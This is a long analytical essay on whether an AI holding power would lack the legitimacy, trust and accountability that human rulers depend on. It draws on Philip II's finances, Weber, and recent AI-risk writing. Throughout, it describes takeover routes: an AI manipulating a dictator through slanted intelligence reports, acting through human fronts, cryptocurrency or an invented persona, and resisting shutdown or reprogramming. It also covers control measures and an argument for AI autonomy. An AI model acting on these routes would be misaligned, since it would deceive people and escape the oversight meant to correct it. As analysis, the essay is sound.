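# Legitimacy, trust and accountability as sources of power an AI might lack

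## What legitimacy, trust and accountability do for people who hold power

Rulers draw on several sources of power at once to get other people to do what they want. Money and armed force are the obvious ones. Others depend on people believing that a ruler has a right to command, has kept his word before, deserves loyalty, or can be taken to court or denied credit if he cheats. Both kinds are called power resources. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask about the second kind, because an AI system that took power, or that people put in charge, might have great ability but few of these resources. How much that would matter depends on what they do for human rulers, and one ordinary piece of royal business involved most of them.

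### A king's order to pay his army

On 3 April 1591 Philip II of Spain contracted with the Genoese banker Tomás Fiesco to pay the Army of Flanders, his troops in the Netherlands. Alvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2021), in *Asientos as sinews of war in the composite superpower*, went through all 24 pages of the contract. Fiesco was to deliver money worth 340,000 ducats, most of it in Antwerp, Lille and other Flemish towns, with about 70,000 due at once and the rest in nine equal monthly instalments. An unskilled labourer then earned a little over one ducat a week. The deliveries take up less than two pages. Nearly everything else concerns how Fiesco would be repaid, because the Crown had no central administration that could gather the revenues of Castile in one place. His agents had to collect them, some in sums as small as 50 ducats.

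An agent collecting money from a tax office brought a payment order that royal officials had drawn up and a second document that instructed the office to pay and proved the Crown's approval. The clerk who read them had probably never seen the king. He only needed to be sure that the papers came from the right office in the right form. He may also have had a personal stake, since tax officials often held the Crown's long-term annuities, which the same taxes serviced. The Crown raised other money for repayments by selling royal posts. The accounts for one repayment of about 42,000 ducats list 87 separate sums, 53 of which were instalments of 50 ducats towards a notary's post. Of the total, 98.5 percent arrived on time. These posts had value only because other people recognised the king's right to grant them.

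The soldiers at the far end of the chain swore on enlisting not to leave without permission and not to mutiny over wages, as *Military Rebellion and Reason of State* (Kattenberg, 2016) describes. They served under hard conditions with unreliable pay, and they mutinied at least 45 times between 1572 and 1607. In the winter of 1599, a year after Philip's death, unpaid men took over the village of Hamont. Their general, Francisco de Mendoza, wanted to punish them by force but reported that he had nobody who could do it without making matters worse. The Infanta Isabella, who held the Netherlands with her husband, Archduke Albert, feared that punishing one man would make the whole camp rebel. Commanders rely on soldiers to punish other soldiers, so each man has reason to obey as long as he expects the rest to obey too. Once enough of them doubt it, the commander's threats have little effect.

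So Albert's officers negotiated. Because the men no longer trusted them as employers to pay, the officers appealed to them as the king's subjects instead. About 2,000 of the mutineers, by then quartered in the town of Diest, marched out to fight for Albert at Nieuwpoort in July 1600 while still in open mutiny, but a newer band of mutineers did not respond to a similar plea. Loyalty had persuaded the Diest men to fight one battle before they were paid, but they then went back to their quarters and waited for their money. Their upkeep and back pay cost almost 546,000 escudos, about 16 percent of what Madrid sent to the army in a year.

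Fiesco's trust is harder to explain, because Philip had stopped paying his lenders three times before 1591 and would do so once more, and no court could force him to pay. Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, studied 438 of his loan contracts and argue that bankers could lend to him because they could punish him for defaulting. Genoese bankers supplied two-thirds of his short-term loans through overlapping partnerships. When the king stopped paying in 1575, no member of this network lent to him, since the others could seize the collateral of anyone who did, or withhold what they owed him. Outsiders didn't lend either, because they expected the king to default on them too. Two years later he settled, paying back 62 percent on average, and the lending resumed.

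Alvarez-Nogal and Chamley think "loan" is the wrong word for these contracts, which they read as hiring the bankers to collect and move money. They put more weight on the safeguards written into the contracts. Royal accountants checked the banker's transactions, and if one source of revenue failed, Fiesco could claim another, with judges and enforcement officers to help him. On either account, the king's signature was valuable because breaking his word would leave him worse off, which is what economists mean by a credible commitment.

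According to *Philip II as regent over the Spanish Empire*, Philip knew that he lacked charisma, ruled through officials from his desk, and never left the Iberian peninsula after settling there. His predecessor had travelled. But when the men at Hamont stopped obeying, written orders were not enough. Custom called for a "person of respect" to go and talk to them, and they turned away several envoys before agreeing to deal with Juan de Texeda as Albert's authorised representative.

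### Six resources besides money and force

Pay and punishment run all through this story, but neither explains it without some of the following.

- Recognised legitimacy is the belief, among a ruler's subjects or those who carry out his orders, that he has the right to command. People who believe this accept an order as binding without a new payment or threat each time, and power that works in this way is authority.
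- A reputation is what others know, or think they know, about someone's past conduct. It lets them guess how he will behave before they commit anything, so they cooperate sooner and ask for less security.
- Personal loyalty attaches people to a particular person or family. It can hold them in place for a while when the pay is late or when deserting would be safer.
- Physical presence gives people someone to look at, question and bargain with. A ruler who cannot come himself can send somebody whom they already respect.
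- Legal standing is the capacity to hold office, own property, make contracts and appear in court. Others will deal with a person who has it because they know whom the agreement binds and who will enforce it.
- Accountability means being answerable to others who can demand reasons and impose a penalty. It limits a ruler, but it also brings him partners, because people will risk more on someone who has something to lose that they are able to take away (his punishability) than on someone beyond their reach.

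### Weber on power, domination and legitimacy

The standard vocabulary comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). Weber defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Domination (*Herrschaft*) is a narrower concept, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Weber gives the example of a big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel. Its market position gives it power over them, but it dominates them only if they will obey its orders because they are orders, regardless of content. Domination therefore requires at least some willingness to obey, though the motive can range from habit to calculation.

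Ruling a large number of people normally requires a staff, and something has to keep the staff obedient. Weber thought that pay alone made for an unstable relationship, and that even pay combined with custom, affection and shared ideals was not reliable enough. Normally, he argued, the staff must also believe that the ruler is legitimate. He offered this as a generalisation from experience and allowed for exceptions. A ruler whose guards share his interests and whose subjects are helpless can drop even the pretence of a right to rule, though Weber added that the basis of the ruler's authority over the guards still matters. Some later writers doubt that legitimacy explains obedience at all.

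Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, asked when and why men obey, and answered with three grounds on which a ruler can claim legitimacy.

Legal-rational authority rests on rules and offices. People obey an officeholder because the rules put him there, and only within the limits of the office. Weber's example is an elected president. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most American steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court revoked the order, as the University of Central Florida's *The Presidency* recounts. The order had exceeded the powers of his office, but Truman remained president and kept the rest of his authority.

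Traditional authority rests on long custom. People owe obedience to the chief personally, within the limits custom sets, and the introduction to the English edition of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* points out that no clear line divides his position from his private life. Philip II is a fair example, as he inherited his throne and Catholic doctrine held that his right to rule came from God. His clerks and their paperwork look more like legal-rational authority, and Weber did not expect to find any of the three types in pure form.

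Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person. Weber's examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, even though Weber granted that Smith might have been a very sophisticated swindler. The classification depends only on how followers regard their leader. But a charismatic leader who keeps failing to benefit his followers is likely to lose them, and Weber mentions Chinese emperors who had to do public penance for droughts and floods.

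Weber had only people in mind, and how the three kinds would apply to an AI is an open question.

### Belief in a right to rule, the right itself, and putting up with it

Legitimacy in Weber's sense is people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. Philosophers more often use the word to mean an actual moral right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes these as the descriptive and normative concepts. A government that claims the right to rule and gets enough compliance has authority in practice, whether or not it has that right. Here, "legitimacy" means the belief and "moral legitimacy" means the right.

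The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's account of legitimacy leaves out people's own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beetham thinks power is legitimate only when it can be justified in terms of what the people under it believe, and it isn't enough that they believe it is legitimate. For example, an impostor is legitimate in Weber's sense until he is found out, but he isn't legitimate in Beetham's sense if his followers' own principles would condemn what he is really doing.

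Acceptance is weaker than either. The townspeople of Diest lived with the mutineers for eleven months. Tenants found horses stabled in their parlours, and the town levied extra taxes with the consent of the mutineers' elected leader. People complied, but nothing suggests they thought the mutineers had any right to be there. A clerk scribbled on the court register that those who have tasted a mutiny know what it is. Weber also recognized that people may submit because they are helpless, or fake loyalty for personal gain.

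Writers on automated decision systems, meaning software that wholly or partly makes decisions about people in matters such as bail or hiring, often confuse legitimacy with something else. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) identify two versions of this mistake. Some writers treat legitimacy as a matter of what the public believes or accepts, but Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Others treat it as a matter of how accurate, fair, efficient or expert the decisions are. Borrowing a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold power from the questions of how the holder uses it and for what ends. They argue that good answers about the use of power do not settle who is entitled to hold it. For example, being far better with money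 than your friend does not entitle you to run your friend's finances.

The philosopher Joseph Raz, by contrast, held that authority is normally justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. That test alone might well justify putting you in charge of your friend's money, though Stone and Mittelstadt would still object that nobody gave you the job. The dispute matters for AI because skill is what a powerful AI would most obviously have to offer, and on Raz's view skill could go a long way towards a moral right to direct people. Whether people would in fact obey is a separate question that depends on what they believe, and they can obey without a theory of moral legitimacy, as the clerk in Castile did.

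### An AI that holds power and a human who rules by means of AI

Whether an AI that sought or held power would lack legitimacy, trust and accountability, and whether that would stop it, depends on who is supposed to be in charge. The AI might earn some of these resources, borrow or imitate others, or not need them.

Suppose first that an AI holds power itself. It makes the decisions, others carry them out, and no human can overrule it. The doubt is then about the top of the chain, because the clerk, the soldier and the banker would each have to decide whether to treat the AI's word as they treated the king's.

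A human who rules by means of AI, such as a president or a general, already has a name, an office, a record and a body that others can lock up. AI might make such a person less dependent on clerks and soldiers by doing work that once required their cooperation. Stone and Mittelstadt place this human power with the officials who use a system and the firms that design it. One of their cases is COMPAS, a program that gave American judges risk scores to use in deciding whom to detain before trial. In their account, the program itself held no power, but the company behind it, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

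A human front, who signs whatever an AI has decided, looks from outside exactly like a ruler who uses an AI as a tool, so either can be mistaken for the other. Telling them apart requires knowing who could change the decision and make the change last.

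## The view that an AI would lack what human power rests on

Fiesco's agents could collect tax money in Castile because clerks accepted their papers, and a much cleverer man without papers would have collected nothing. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI could be in that man's position. She was responding to the claim that AI systems more intelligent than any human would take control of the world and might destroy humanity, a danger known as an existential risk or "x-risk".

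### Power from a place in society

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of ordinary ability in the modern United States. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice until nightfall, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob can do more because he inherited knowledge and tools that other people built up over many generations, and because banks and the internet let him deal with millions of strangers.

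An AI could probably get most of the knowledge that human power rests on by reading, and Grace guesses that AIs would coordinate with one another better than people do. But what a person can do also depends on whether they have a job, whether anyone pays them or listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. Other people grant these things and may withhold them from an AI. Without legal rights, an AI would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. It probably wouldn't earn wages either, because nobody has to pay a machine to motivate it, so the money from its work would go to its owners. Grace allows, though, that an AI writing advertisements might slip in something that serves its own goals.

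Grace knows of no good reason to expect greater intelligence to make up for what an AI would lack. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a sizeable advantage but far from domination. One objection is that humans are too similar in ability for us to learn much by comparing them. Grace answers that in chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while perhaps 400 to 2,800 separate an amateur from someone moving at random. This is good evidence that human ability varies a lot, but weaker evidence about an AI far above the best human, since no one that capable has ever competed for power.

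Her argument from trust applies even if employers are free to use an AI and it does the job somewhat better than a person with good software. Nobody understands these systems well enough to be sure what their values are or how they will behave in a given case. An AI whose goals differ slightly from its employer's will do the work slightly less well. Even if its goals are fine, the employer can't know that and has to take the risk into account. Suppose an AI would bring in an extra $10,000 a year, and its employer sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000, so the employer should turn the AI down even if it is safe, just as an employer might turn down an honest bookkeeper who has no references.

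Employing an AI can be worth the risk if it is far better than the alternatives or if little can go wrong. Grace accepts that AI systems might be useful enough for people to employ them despite the risk.

### Power that people withhold on purpose

Grace mostly describes what people might happen not to give an AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn this into a policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to worry about, and they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. This is broader than getting other people to do what one wants. The fear of an AI takeover involves two steps, from more capability to more power, and from more power to a loss of human control. Many people with this fear doubt anyone can prevent the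 first step, so they work on alignment, which means making the AI's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, but want to stop it from turning into power.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods largely from ordinary engineering. Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, auditors check it before and after release, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a human to approve every action, because they expect that either the reviewer would approve actions without checking them or the business would lose out to competitors that skip the review.

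Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI to get access in stages. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass through these stages undetected. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it.

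The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time. Against a far more capable system, it thinks they would help about as much as a strong password against a national intelligence service. Organisations facing such an opponent also have to worry about the loyalty of their own people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI won't get so far ahead, because people will have AI to help them too. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the gap can become, and limits on access look much more useful if it stays small.

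Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the driverless car. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. It lost its licence and fell behind, and by the time of the essay it was due to close, while Waymo had the best safety record. The licence gave regulators power over Cruise because it was a company with a business to lose. It is less clear what regulators could take from an AI that had no owner. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case that went badly, in which social media companies competed to make their recommendation algorithms more aggressive and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to the algorithm.

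The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025). He advises against ceding much power in the first place to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Firms already delegate work to people who may have their own agendas, and they manage the risk by limiting those people's access and reviewing their work. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several colleagues, had warned that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on human checks. Lee answers that many banks and hospitals could already work faster with less oversight but keep it because a serious mistake would do them more harm than the delay. He adds that if an AI can design a factory in five minutes but building it takes months, spending a week reviewing the plans delays the project very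 little.

Some social scientists doubt that an AI could hold power at all. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which people also tend to talk about as if they had intentions. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the power belongs to the people who use the models.

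Farrell and Shalizi also explain why intelligence has limits in government. Officials at the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation could settle this, because there was no agreed way to weigh the two goals. This strengthens Grace's case, because when a question has no correct answer, being cleverer doesn't give others much reason to accept your choice, and it matters more whether they think you are entitled to make it.

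### What the view predicts

Grace describes what the world might look like if she is right. AI systems do impressive work, but where trust matters and they are not much better than people, employers often prefer people using less autonomous software. AIs don't own property, vote or get paid, and people generally treat them with suspicion. Their owners keep the proceeds. The AIs gain power slowly if at all, although Grace thinks they might take it in the long run if nothing else changes.

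She also thinks the barrier could fail, because AIs might be very persuasive and people might willingly hand them power after hearing moving claims that AIs are an oppressed minority. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI persuasion should be limited to the level of the most charismatic people so far.

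None of this would stop a human from using AI to gain power. If the owners of AI systems collect everything those systems earn, they will have more money and need fewer employees. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about this kind of concentrated power than about an AI seizing power for itself.

### What people had handed over by 2026

The premise about trust still held in 2026, because people still could not check an AI's values by looking inside it. In May, Farrell and Shalizi reported that much of what happens inside large language models remains obscure, and that researchers who try to interpret it face "stark challenges".

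Many people gave AI agents access anyway. Early in the year, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger launched the agent now known as OpenClaw. According to RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026), all kinds of people soon had it answering their email and text messages, scheduling their meetings and managing their files without human oversight. Some let it automate scripts that could change data or write and apply new code. Lee had expected people to be more careful. He recommended giving each copy of an agent its own closed environment, which would usually contain no real user data. But he admitted he got tired of approving commands he often didn't understand, and gave his own coding agent blanket permission for many of them.

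The expected-loss sum helps explain this. Answering email is tedious, and a disaster probably seems unlikely to most users, so they accept the risk. But access to an inbox is often enough to reset its owner's passwords and impersonate them, so users may be handing over more than they think.

Other people gave agents more independence without giving them much power. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes setting several research agents to work from a coffee shop and then going for a hike while they read thousands of papers. His job means he knows the risks better than most users, but the agents only wrote reports, which he could ignore. More is at stake with driverless taxis, because people trust them with their lives. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, points out that these taxis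 would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action, and that they must make split-second decisions without asking anyone. They took over two decades to develop and their operators need licences, so their path was much closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor described than OpenClaw's was.

Doctors and officials began using AI before their institutions had decided much about it. The AI Futures Project cites surveys from around 2024 and 2025 in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It argues that the boldest users, rather than cautious hospitals, determine how quickly AI is adopted. This is a serious problem for the idea that society will withhold power from AI, since thousands of people decide separately what to give it. Still, a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for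 mistakes in a treatment plan can reject its answer, and the surveys provide little evidence of how often people defer to AI when they consult it.

The armed forces are a bigger gap in the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Farrell and Shalizi report that a senior Pentagon official wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. They also quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who reportedly expects "AI as governments". This is only one former official's prediction, but it shows that some people with influence over policy are willing to consider putting an AI in office.

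The prediction about trust has partly failed, since people have let AI systems read their mail and drive them around without being able to verify the systems' values. The prediction about ownership has done better, since the AI does not own the proceeds of its work in any of these cases. The people or firms that gave the AI access can also still take that access away, though this may become harder as they come to depend on the AI.

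### Firms that AIs run for themselves

Grace's argument from trust is about humans who decide whether to employ an AI. Critics reply that human distrust would stop mattering once AIs could start their own companies. These companies could hire, buy from and sell to other AIs, some of which might be copies of the same system. The argument about Alice and Bob would then apply to AIs too. If people are powerful because they share knowledge and work together, a large population of AIs could become powerful in the same way.

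This reply assumes that AIs can trust one another. Two AIs with different goals may understand each other no better than humans understand them. Copies start out with the same goals, but they won't necessarily cooperate. If each copy wants its own firm to make the most money, they will compete.

It also assumes that the firms can manage without people. At present humans own the power stations, the land and the chip factories, so an AI firm would have to sell something that humans want. Human distrust would then matter again, though perhaps not very much, since people buy cheap goods from companies whose motives they suspect.

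Finally, an AI can't have a firm unless people allow it. A company needs legal standing, and Grace says people may refuse to grant AIs legal rights. An AI might get around a refusal by holding cryptocurrency or having a person sign for it. To prevent that, governments would have to find the people who act for AIs in every country where such a firm could operate. Some of those people might help willingly. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* points out that a few people want AI to be as capable and independent as possible, even if humans go extinct, because they see it as the next step in evolution.

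## The view that an AI could earn, borrow or imitate these resources

An AI might make up for resources it lacks. It could earn power by making decisions well, so that people let it make more of them. It could borrow power by acting through someone who already has standing, such as an official who follows its advice, a company or a hired person. For example, a person who signs contracts for an AI lets it use legal standing it doesn't have. It could also imitate a person, giving itself a name and a made-up past, so that others treat it like anyone else.

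### Earning power by doing the work well

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked his interviewer to imagine two financial advisers, a woman with a life story to empathise with and an AI that has no life story or emotions but gives better advice. "Which one will you follow?" he asked, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). An investor who has seen the AI give good advice for ten years has some reason to trust it, even without knowing how it works. This partly answers Grace's worry about employing an AI whose values nobody can check, because past results are a kind of reference. But they are a better guide to how the AI will handle ordinary decisions than to how it will act when it could gain far more by cheating.

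*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence through many small decisions to rely on AI, even if no AI sought power. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike or stop buying a product, but more because institutions need them. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Businesses therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If a government treats its soldiers too badly, they may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it.

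Competition could remove an AI's need for these resources. Suppose one company lets an AI choose its suppliers and investments, while its rival has managers check every choice. If the AI chooses well, the rival is slower and has higher costs, so it must drop the checks or lose business. The AI never gets tired, its owner can copy it for the price of computing power, and nobody has to pay it a minimum wage. People then have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

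As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and strikes stop hurting employers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also loses a reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and can keep its elites and army loyal without taxing everyone else. Giving people a share of the AI profits would support them, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

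The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Those states still need human officials and soldiers, so we can't learn from them what happens when a government needs neither. And if some essential work still requires people, those people will keep some bargaining power.

It also matters who gains the power that most people lose. With an army of machines, the general at Hamont could have ignored his mutineers, but the power would have gone to him and the archduke, both humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a small group of people might gain in this way. They think a great deal of power could also pass in effect to AI systems, whose work may be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee.

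In this account, the manager drops the checks because a competitor did, and nobody has to believe that an AI has a right to decide. AI could therefore come to make most decisions without legitimacy in Weber's sense, although good results might later lead people to see it as legitimate.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts like this one describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they think is coming, as when depositors who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and ruin it. Fear of AI could similarly produce political movements and new laws before AI has replaced many workers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including limits on what AIs may own and rules requiring human oversight. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps,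 because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička makes a conflict seem likely, but who would win remains unclear.

The change may begin with people who use AI rather than with AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work expresses different values from the work people would do alone, important decisions could drift away from human values even though people still sign them.

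### Borrowing power from people who already have it

Grace argued that much of a person's power comes from their place in society. Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, accepts much the same premise but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks people are giving AI such a place. His example is a top corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is more powerful than any lion inside the American legal system. An AI in a bank or a ministry is in the lawyer's position, so it doesn't have to start by building factories and an army.

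Harari says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He warns that a dictator who relies on AI gains a subordinate that may become far more capable than he is. One person holds all the power in a dictatorship, so an AI could control the state by controlling the dictator, without replacing him. Harari thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they tend to be extremely paranoid. For example, an AI that sorts a president's intelligence reports could exaggerate the signs of disloyalty and get him to dismiss the ministers who would have told him to ignore the AI. The orders would still go out in his name, and the army would obey them for the same reasons as before.

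In a democracy, an AI would also have to get past courts, legislators and the press. Harari thinks this kind of takeover is far easier under authoritarian rule, where the AI would need only enough trust from those at the top. That trust could be hard to win, because the paranoia that makes a dictator easy to manipulate should also make him suspicious of a machine he doesn't understand. He could also set several AIs to check one another.

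Roman history is also an imperfect guide. A general could overthrow an emperor because soldiers would follow him and accept him as the next emperor. An AI adviser would be more like the eunuchs and concubines Harari also mentions, who had influence only through the ruler. If the ruler died, the AI would have to win over his successor. The AI might also work for somebody else. Harari told the Davos audience that AIs would probably be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most likely in the United States or China. If a president's AI adviser followed secret instructions from the firm that built it, the president would be the puppet of the people who ran that firm.

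Elected politicians could lose influence gradually. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a decision has passed from people to an AI. Harari heard two accounts of how the Israeli army used AI to choose targets in Gaza. In one, the army bombed the targets the AI selected, with very little human review. In the other, the AI flagged a building and human analysts then examined the evidence thoroughly. Harari did not know which account to believe and thought that practice had probably varied during the war. People carried out the strikes in both accounts, but only in the first did the AI largely choose the targets.

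An AI could borrow a company's legal standing. The law in many countries treats companies as persons that can own property and sue. New Zealand has extended this status to rivers and India to certain gods, but, as Harari notes, humans have always made the decisions for such legal persons. An AI could make a company's decisions while the directors signed the papers. It could also pay someone to go to a meeting or open a bank account.

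Whoever lends authority can usually take it back. The president can stop reading the AI's reports, the directors can refuse to sign, and the hired person can go to the police. An AI that could lose its position quickly would have to keep these people happy, so it would have less power than it seemed to have.

Taking authority back may be very hard, though, since a ministry that dismissed its clerks ten years ago can't quickly bring them back. Harari grants that people could shut down an AI that malfunctioned in one company or tried to launch nuclear missiles. But once AI is at work throughout the world's hospitals, schools and armies, he thinks turning it all off would be as unrealistic as shutting down the Industrial Revolution.

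This argument works better for AI as a whole than for any one system, because a ministry that can't manage without AI may still be able to change suppliers. Philip II's Genoese bankers had a hold over him because they acted together. Dependence on AI would give a particular system that kind of hold only if AI systems also acted together or one supplier had a monopoly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. A ministry could preserve those means by keeping some trained clerks, though it would have to pay them even when it didn't need them.

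### Imitating a person

Online, people often know a stranger only through messages, pictures and a record of past dealings, and an AI can produce all of these. Harari said at Davos that bots have been operating as "functional persons" on social media for at least a decade. He sees no evidence that AIs feel anything, but he thinks an AI that has read countless love poems can describe love better than any human poet.

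An AI that imitates a person can also build a real record of reliability. Suppose an AI trades under the name of an invented woman and pays every supplier on time for five years. The suppliers have good reason to believe that their customer pays, even though they are wrong about who she is. This record would help the AI get credit as it would a person, at least until the suppliers found out and began to wonder what else was false. Invented jobs or school friends would be riskier, because a single phone call could expose them.

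A persona can outlast the system that first presented it. In early 2023, a volatile and sometimes hostile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1. AI companies now usually modify their public models to prevent this. Sydney became well known without anyone planning it, but it gained no money or office as a result.

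An AI can no longer imitate a human when somebody asks to see a passport or meet in person. It would then have to borrow trust and legitimacy from someone who appears on its behalf.

### Gaining power through trade and legal rights

If AIs had legal rights, they would have less need for human fronts or false names. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, mainly to protect humans. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. Suppose its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent, while a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The owner will want to turn it off or reprogram it, and an AI that can plan will want to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off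 if neither attacked.

A court couldn't enforce a contract between people and an AI not to destroy each other, because neither side could sue after being destroyed. Smaller contracts might work, because a court could enforce them. People could, for example, give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each trade benefits both sides and gives them a reason to keep the other around for the next one. Suppose victory is worth 50 to an AI, ignoring the cost of the fight, and each year of trade is worth 10. The AI does better by trading if it expects the trade to last more than five years. If people have so little to offer that a year of trade is worth only 1, it must expect more than fifty years. Salib and Goldstein argue that people will have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even AIs that were better than people at every task might gain by concentrating on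 what they did best and leaving some of the other work to people.

People would also have to convince AIs that they would respect the AIs' property. If AIs came to own most of the world's capital within a few years, governments that answered only to human voters might be tempted to tax it away. AIs that expected this would have a reason to seize power first.

Trade could keep the peace and still leave AIs with most of the power. The writer Matthew Barnett finds this acceptable. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, but nobody attacks or robs them. He compares humans to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance as a class although many aristocrats stayed rich or became richer. He argues that because we let children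 grow up and become powerful, we have no moral reason to refuse an AI the same freedom merely because it isn't biological. Barnett accepts that we know much less about how AIs will turn out than about how children will, and he favours giving AIs freedoms gradually.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the decline of the aristocracy as a warning that owning capital may not be enough to keep power in a fast-growing economy. They fear that AIs could outbid people for land and energy, while states that no longer needed people would have little reason to protect them. Even if AIs gained control of a government legally, they could then pass laws that reduced people's rights and, later, their share of resources.

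Barnett's definition of "peaceful" excludes cases in which AIs later turn hostile or people lose all their rights. But people would have to decide whether to hand over power before they knew how the AIs would use it.

A reader of *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* asked how AIs would get rich, since humans start out with all the wealth. The people who overtook the aristocrats did so by earning wages, but AIs would probably earn only enough to keep themselves running unless laws or strong social norms raised their pay. Barnett replied that independent AIs might come about in several ways. For example, an AI built to serve a billionaire might resist shutdown after his death and keep doing what it thought he would have wanted. It could then have a fortune to spend without ever earning a wage, though the money would normally belong to his heirs or a trust, and they would have to leave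 the AI in charge of it.

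## The view that a capable enough AI would not need them

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes her point that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) cited a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than fifty years later, armies still need human soldiers, but some researchers think AI could bring about the change she described.

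On this view, Philip II needed legitimacy and loyalty only because he relied on human clerks and soldiers to do his work. A ruler whose machines could fight, work and administer would need neither.

### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

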